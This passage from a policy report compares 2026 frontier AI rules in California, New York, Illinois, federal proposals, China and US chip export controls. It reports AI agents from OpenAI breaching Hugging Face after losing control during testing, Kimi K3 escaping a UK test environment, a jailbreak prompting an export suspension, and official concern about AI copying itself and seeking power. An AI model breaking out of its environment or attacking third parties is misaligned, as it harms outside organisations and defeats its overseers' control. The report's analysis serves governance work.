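The framework closely resembles the one companies promised at Seoul, and each company still chooses its own danger thresholds. But California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework. The developer can instead weaken the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

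SB 53 is stricter than the EU AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The penalties are small, though. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.001% for a company with revenue of $100 billion, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU Act. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

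California returned to audits in September 2026 with two laws on who may conduct them. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers still don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their legal liability.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

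New York is more demanding in other ways. Developers have 72 hours, not 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately held, its owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The state's financial regulator also has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). When Hochul signed the bill, her office gave the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

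Illinois based its law on the other two and became the first state to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. KPMG thinks only a few companies currently meet the thresholds for large developers.

### Capable developers below the thresholds

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the 2026 Accord. Both have far more than $500 million in revenue, so under SB 53 either company has the same duties as the Accord's signatories if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The results are less reassuring for other kinds of company, as these invented examples show.

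| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American company outside the Accord | 3 × 10^26 | $100 billion | All duties |
| American start-up with $5 billion from investors | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | Basic duties, no civil penalty |
| Chinese laboratory with Californian users | 3 × 10^26 | $600 million | All duties, but hard to enforce |
| Chinese laboratory that trains on a stronger model's outputs | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No duties |

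The start-up's model may be just as dangerous as the large company's, since both took the same amount of computing to train. Yet the start-up isn't required to have a safety framework, and if it never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish anything about it. It is exempt because it has few customers, which is a poor measure of risk. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the company. Even if the start-up's sales rose sharply in 2026, it would not become a large developer until January 2027.

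New York's original test would have covered the start-up. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the test was whether computing costs exceeded $100 million, until amendments replaced it with California's test. A company can easily spend $100 million on training long before it earns $500 million.

SB 53's coverage does not depend on where a developer is based, and making a model available for others to use or copy counts as deploying it. Unlike EU law, SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't escape the law by being in China or by giving its weights away. To collect a penalty, California would still have to convince a court that it had authority over the laboratory, and then find assets to pay it.

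The second Chinese laboratory could avoid SB 53 more easily by staying below its compute threshold. The law counts the computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning. It doesn't mention distillation, so the computing used to generate the stronger model's outputs may not count, though in the EU it often would. Models of a given ability can also fall below a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for that ability halved every year, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take 7.5 × 10^25 next year. The law would no longer apply to it, although the model would be no safer.

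California's lawmakers acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the statute's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the choice of which companies to cover to shape California's approach for years.

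### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This follows from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, under which loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any harm, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

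OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach a third party's security.

California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026, but under older laws. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

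According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The nuisance claim matters most for a developer that has signed nothing, because it requires only harmful conduct, not a misleading statement, and applies regardless of revenue or training compute. If the court accepts the claim, the start-up in the table could be liable for a similar breach even though SB 53 sets no penalty for it.

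The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants an order to change how the company tests its models, which could cost it much more. But a nuisance suit usually comes after the kind of failure that a safety framework is supposed to prevent.

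### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government has shown that it can stop a release without a frontier AI statute. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department notified the company that Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, were now subject to export controls. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations. The government ordinarily uses these rules to restrict physical goods such as advanced chips.

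Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It covered foreign nationals inside the country because export law can treat giving them controlled technology there as an export. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check users' nationalities.

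Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. The government had not explained its concern in detail, but Anthropic believed it was about a "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards. In a statement reported in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the technique exposed minor software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

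Commerce first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary, though a company might reasonably doubt that after the Fable suspension.

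This power applies regardless of a developer's revenue, training compute or consent. But it covers only exports, so it would do little about a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and let only its American staff use it. The regulations also generally don't cover published software, so the department would have to act before an open-weight model was uploaded. Because Anthropic complied, no court has decided whether the order was lawful.

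### Federal bills and the override of state law

For most of 2026, the main federal proposals would have weakened the state laws. A December 2025 executive order discouraged states from regulating AI, but a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. Congress can override a state statute, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. They then split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original draft would have left general consumer protection law in place, so at least the Unfair Competition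 Law claim against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead.

The June draft would have replaced the states' thresholds with some narrower rules and some broader ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so the start-up in the table would have lost even its basic duties. But the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, which would have made it easier to cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

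By December the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | What it would require | Who would assess models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
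| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal safety standards before internal or external use | Government staff inside the company |

All three bills target developers of advanced models, whether or not those developers have signed a pledge. The July version of FRONTIER set different duties for companies of different sizes, so a revenue test could again spare a capable start-up. SAFE would reach furthest into a company's internal work, because government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call it the only one of the three with support from both parties.

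A separate Senate proposal from September 2026 would impose a "duty of care" on frontier developers. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, they would have to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. The paper argues that the largest laboratories can absorb such costs most easily.

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss whether the three main bills would cover foreign or open-weight developers. Even if all three did, their tools would work in some cases and not others. A licensing rule could keep a Singapore company from selling an unapproved model to American businesses. It could hardly stop someone in Seoul from uploading such a model, although a hosting site with American assets might have to remove it. Government evaluators can't work inside a foreign laboratory without its permission.

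SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That could help a hospital if an American company's agent damaged its systems. But if the agent ran on a modified open-weight model from abroad, the hospital might have to establish who was at fault for the attack, and then collect from a publisher with no American assets.

The politics could still change. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill was weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

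### Whether binding American companies helps foreign ones

Critics often object that strict American laws slow down the companies that obey them and give the lead to Chinese developers that don't obey them. In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for a slower pace, President Trump suggested that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The concern in a Civitas Institute commentary is state laws in particular, because a mistake by California could deprive the whole country of useful inventions.

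The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires. SB 53 requires companies to write documents that most leading American developers had already published voluntarily, and it imposes no delays. On paper it also applies to foreign developers, but California can enforce it much more easily against a company in San Francisco than one in Beijing.

A law requiring approval before release would reduce the American lead more. If approval took 18 days, as long as the Fable 5 suspension, and Chinese developers faced no similar delay, the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model would shrink from 93 days to about 75. A 90-day wait would almost eliminate it. But American companies could keep developing new models while they waited, so their technical lead would shrink less than the gap between releases. Chinese developers that rely on distilling American models would also have to wait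 for those models to be released.

The objection is strongest against a limit on development itself, which the SAFE AI Act would allow. A company that has to slow its research falls behind competitors that don't, unless something else holds them back, such as a shortage of advanced chips. A government might still accept a smaller lead in exchange for safer models at home, where most of its leading developers work and where the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from.

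### What American law means for the four test developers

The Texas laboratory can't avoid SB 53 by staying out of California if Californians use its model. But with three hundred staff, it may earn less than $500 million a year. It would then have only the basic duties and face no civil penalty under SB 53. If its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it has none of these duties. General law still applies if its agents attack someone, and the Commerce Department could order it to cut off foreign users.

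The Singapore firm is in much the same position if it sells to Californians, except that the state would have trouble collecting any penalty. SB 53 puts no duty on the firm's customers, so an insurer in Los Angeles could keep using the model without breaking that law. Some of the federal bills might bar the firm from the American market, but none has passed.

The Seoul institute gives its model away and has little revenue, so it would not count as a large developer. Its dozen researchers are also unlikely to have the computing power to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. If they did, SB 53 would require them to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but they would face no penalty for failing to do so.

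These laws have little effect on the foreign military laboratory, which releases nothing in the United States and would have immunity as part of a foreign state. California doesn't regulate an American military laboratory very closely either, since SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

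## Chinese law on Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot signed none of the three main pledges, and American and European regulators would struggle to collect a fine from them. But Chinese law binds all three, as well as Zhipu (Z.ai). China has required companies to register public chatbots with the government since August 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. The Chinese rules mostly concern the content chatbots produce for people in China. They do much less about dangerous uses abroad or loss of control, though China began to address both in 2026.

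### What a company must do before releasing a chatbot

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies' software can use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in practice these requirements cover public chatbots and image generators, and that 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024.

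A company preparing to launch a chatbot has to do roughly the following:

1. It checks that its training data and any model it builds on come from lawful sources, and that it has consent or another legal basis for using personal information.
2. It prepares documents showing that the data complies, that the people who labelled the data followed the rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the chatbot after launch.
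3. It tests the model for 31 risks listed in a national standard from 2025. They fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.
4. It builds in visible labels for AI-generated content and hidden ones in each file's metadata.
5. It completes the security assessment and the filing, and includes material about its labels.
6. If it wants to offer an app, it shows the labelling material to the app store, which has to check it.

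The national standard is formally only a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues describe its documents and tests as requirements that a provider must meet before launch. Concordia AI likewise thinks the filing process resembles a licensing regime.

After launch, the company must stop illegal content, correct the model and report the problem. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

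The label requirements come from the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Zhipu among the companies that took steps to comply. Zhipu's chatbot, for example, adds a disclaimer to any text a user copies.

### Penalties and enforcement

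Regulators can warn a company, order it to correct a problem and, in serious cases, suspend its service. Fines come from other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, which China amended with effect from 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave. That is less than a third of the maximum penalty under SB 53 and a small sum for Alibaba, which would lose far more money if it were barred from running its chatbot.

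The amended law also has a new article on AI, which supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and security oversight. The National Law Review (2025) describes its provisions as principles, so the article probably gives developers few specific new duties.

Most penalties in 2025 were for content or missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In June, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of a companion app whose characters had produced vulgar material. By then, platforms had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, at the regulator's direction. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), later punished two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.

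Another set of binding rules, for AI services that simulate human personalities, took effect on 15 July 2026. *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (People's Daily, 2026) explains that these services may not encourage self-harm or make users emotionally dependent on them.

### Private models and exported weights

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, including Chinese companies that serve only foreign customers. If Moonshot trained a model far more capable than any it has released, and used it only to write its own code, the Measures would not require it to assess or file the model. SB 53 is stricter about internal use.

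Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because the Interim Measures regulate services rather than model weights. Once Zhipu has posted a model's weights, someone in Brazil can remove the safeguards and run the altered model for Brazilian customers without filing anything in China. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (cited in Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

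China may be about to close part of this gap. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed to ban or license exports of 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights or core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP. No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached this level, and the largest took about 2 × 10^25. By the same estimates, no released Chinese model would bring its developer under SB 53, which has the same threshold, although the largest exceed the EU's.
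- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, so this test could cover a great many models.

Some exports would be banned outright, including tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

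The table compares the filing rules with the draft licensing rules for a model that meets one of the three tests.

| What the Chinese developer does | 2023 filing rules | Draft export licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the public in China | Assessment and filing | Not an export |
| Uses the model only inside the company in China | No duties | Not an export |
| Serves only foreign customers, from computers in China | No duties | Probably excluded |
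| Runs the model for foreigners on its own servers abroad | No duties | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Posts new weights for anyone to download | Probably no duties | Licence, possibly automatic |

The table's "probably excluded" is based on an analysis by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), which describes an exclusion for model services in the ministries' proposals. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports the automatic licences. If officials grant them to nearly every open-weight release, the new rules will give China a record of what its companies publish but will block few releases. Weights that are already public are exempt, so ChinaTalk thinks companies have a reason to rush out new models before the rules become final.

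The consultation closed on 15 November. For now, exporters of the listed technologies must register their exports, but Akin considers it unsettled which activities the requirement covers. It is unclear whether a free upload to a hosting site counts.

The draft seems to have affected companies already. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities. Alibaba could also have withheld the weights for commercial reasons, since giving them away costs it revenue.

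### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Zhang and colleagues find that China's regulations mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A company can pass the 31-risk assessment without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developer's control. A draft from February 2024 did direct providers to pay attention to such long-term risks, including self-replication and weapons.

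Chinese officials have written about these dangers at length, but mostly in non-binding documents. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework has covered loss of control since 2024. Its 2025 version describes a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Mills reports a third version, from September 2026, which extends to agents and open-source models.

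A May 2026 policy on agents goes further, requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. This requirement is hard to enforce without a specified level of performance. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could set one.

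The same report mentions that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute. It's hard to see which of the 31 risks would have led Moonshot to test for such an escape. A newer state-led benchmark may not help much either, since the concerns it addresses are data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

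Zhang and colleagues propose using the existing filing system. Before registering a model, the authorities would also require a frontier safety policy and catastrophic-risk tests from its developer. The policy, much like the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, would name several dangerous abilities beyond the model's current level and the precautions the company would take for each. For the tests, the regulator could use the suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.

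This would be a fairly small legal change to a process companies already go through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would work less well against unforeseen dangers, and that companies auditing themselves may report too little. It would also have the same gaps as the filing system. A developer that kept its most capable model private would never have to register it, so the duty would have to begin earlier, perhaps at the start of a large training run. Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the duty in a future AI law, which could set this earlier starting point.

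Such a law may be coming. On 3 November 2026 an official at China's economic planning agency said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI models throughout their life cycle, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The official also called on developers to disclose safety risks and incidents.

### China's own pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before each release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits and study the risks of newer systems such as agents.

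Only three of the 17 companies that first signed the Chinese pledge, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the Seoul commitments. The other 14 include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. No company from outside China signed the Chinese pledge. Moonshot signed neither at first, though five more companies joined the Chinese pledge when the alliance updated it in July 2025.

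Chinese companies had a chance to sign the Seoul commitments. The drafters approached them before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, which adds that the companies' absence didn't necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. The two are similar on testing and risk management, but the Chinese text omits the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous and sets no deadline for publishing a safety framework. The 2025 update added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

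### Whether Chinese law can replace international commitments

The Chinese state can change what its companies do much faster than any pledge can. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect. In early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese offices, regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Moving abroad may not put a company out of the state's reach. Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

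On this view, it hardly matters that DeepSeek didn't sign at Seoul. Mistral did sign and still published no framework, whereas DeepSeek would have to test for biological risks if the Chinese government required all developers to do so.

The objection is that foreigners can't check what Chinese companies do. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the findings. The Interim Measures require inspectors to keep companies' commercial secrets, and China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its AI companies.

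Beijing's priorities might also change, or differ from those of other governments. Another analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese leaders' immediate aim is economic growth, and that they may have limited motivation to address catastrophic risks, "as elsewhere". The export draft also has mixed aims. The commerce ministry presents it as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk reads the licensing of frontier models as mainly a way to protect Chinese know-how.

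I find the first argument convincing about China's power and the second convincing about what other countries can safely assume. A foreign government worried about a Chinese model needs some evidence of how the developer tested it, and neither domestic law nor the Seoul commitments currently provide much. The dialogue channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 might help a little. According to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, the two governments would use it to discuss AI risks and communicate about incidents.

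### The four test developers seen from Beijing

A laboratory in Hangzhou that had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese ones would still have the same filing, testing and labelling duties as Alibaba if it offered a chatbot to the Chinese public. It could avoid the filing by keeping its model private or serving only foreigners, although China's export rules might then apply.

Article 20 of the Interim Measures on generative AI tells the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to have other agencies take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. If an American company sold people in Shanghai access to a chatbot that broke the rules, the CAC could have it blocked without first collecting a fine in the United States. The amended Cybersecurity Law also covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity,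 where the old version covered only harm to critical infrastructure. If the American company's AI agents broke into a Shanghai bank and caused grave damage, China could freeze any of the company's assets within its reach.

The Seoul institute probably has no duties in China when it posts its weights, because it provides no service there. But a Chinese company that turned the model into a public chatbot would be a provider and would have to file it.

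Foreign military laboratories offer nothing to the Chinese public, so they do not have to file anything. Chinese military laboratories that use their models only internally are exempt for the same reason.

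## Export controls on chips and cloud computing

Chinese law can bind developers such as Moonshot, but other governments can't make Beijing use it against the risks they worry about. The United States has instead put pressure on the companies that supply Chinese developers. This can work without Moonshot's cooperation because Moonshot needs advanced chips, the best of which come from Nvidia, and Nvidia has to obey American law.

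### From chip design to cloud customer

An AI chip passes through many companies before a developer can use it, and American rules apply to most of them.

| Link in the chain | Typical companies | What US rules can make them refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Toolmakers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Machines for advanced Chinese chip factories |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Sales of advanced chips to restricted buyers |
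| Manufacture and packaging | Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC | Advanced chips for designers without approved status |
| Data centre | Owners and operators of AI servers | Large amounts of computing for Chinese companies |
| Cloud customer | Firms that rent computing to train models for others | Nothing directly, but a supplier may have to cut them off |

Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, but the American government claims authority over the chips through its foreign direct product rules. These rules apply US export law to a foreign-made item if certain American technology or software went directly into producing it, or if the factory's main equipment depends on such technology. Hardly any foundry can make an advanced chip without American tools, so the rules cover nearly all advanced chips. A second set of rules covers foreign products that contain American parts.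 These rules normally exempt a product if the American share of its value is small, but not if the part is an advanced AI chip bound for a forbidden use.

The United States claims authority even over the use of China's own chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

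These controls reach unusually far for a national law, and none of the traditional grounds of jurisdiction fits them neatly. They are easier to enforce than Ofcom's or the Garante's rules were, because American officials can't raid a data centre in Malaysia but can forbid Nvidia to sell to it again. The United States has also used rewards with allied countries. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls.

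### Renting the chips that China couldn't buy

The United States first restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later it began requiring a licence to export such chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Neither rule clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and their data centres served Chinese customers.

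The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Under its main test, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

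A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals the combined TPP of about 750 H100s.

That is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. If 750 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need more than a year to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Matching the largest Chinese training run known in October, at about 2 × 10^25, would take them over two years. (Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times.)

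BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted companies receive at one site, or across sites linked to work as one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Neither company exceeds the threshold, but the combined 800 chips do, so the operator needs a licence. It would need one even if it had bought the chips years ago for Malaysian customers, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The same test applies to American operators abroad.

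Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. Suppliers also have to check whom the customers serve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

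The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it or blacklist companies there, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

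### What the November rule leaves open

The rule requires a licence to supply Chinese companies, and BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If BIS grants most applications, the rule will mainly give it a record of which customers rent what computing capacity.

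Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. A court could conceivably uphold the limits on shipping chips to these data centres but strike down any limit on the service itself.

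BIS now says that these rentals have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies in breach to report themselves. Many operators will find this surprising because, according to Hogan Lovells, BIS told data centres as recently as May 2026 that they could keep using, until further notice, chips they had received without the required licence.

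The rule also has practical gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without any site reaching the threshold. It could use them to run experiments or serve customers, but it could hardly train one very large model, because BIS would count the sites together if they were linked. The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, and an operator may struggle to check what a customer is using its chips for. Since the rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, it doesn't obviously cover chips that never leave the United States.

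### Evidence that the controls slow developers

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the most specific forecast. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K4 would have been due around January 2027, but a person familiar with the company now estimates mid-2027.

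This account of what might happen comes from one anonymous source, and the worst case assumes that Moonshot gets no licensed computing power and finds no substitute. But some effects are already visible. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe instead, but the threshold applies there too.

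Zhipu's delays are harder to attribute to the rule. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release, and the rule took effect only on the 19th of that month. One of Reuters' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, a kind of supply control that the companies run themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects those defences to slow smaller updates first and the computing limits to hurt the large training runs behind flagship models.

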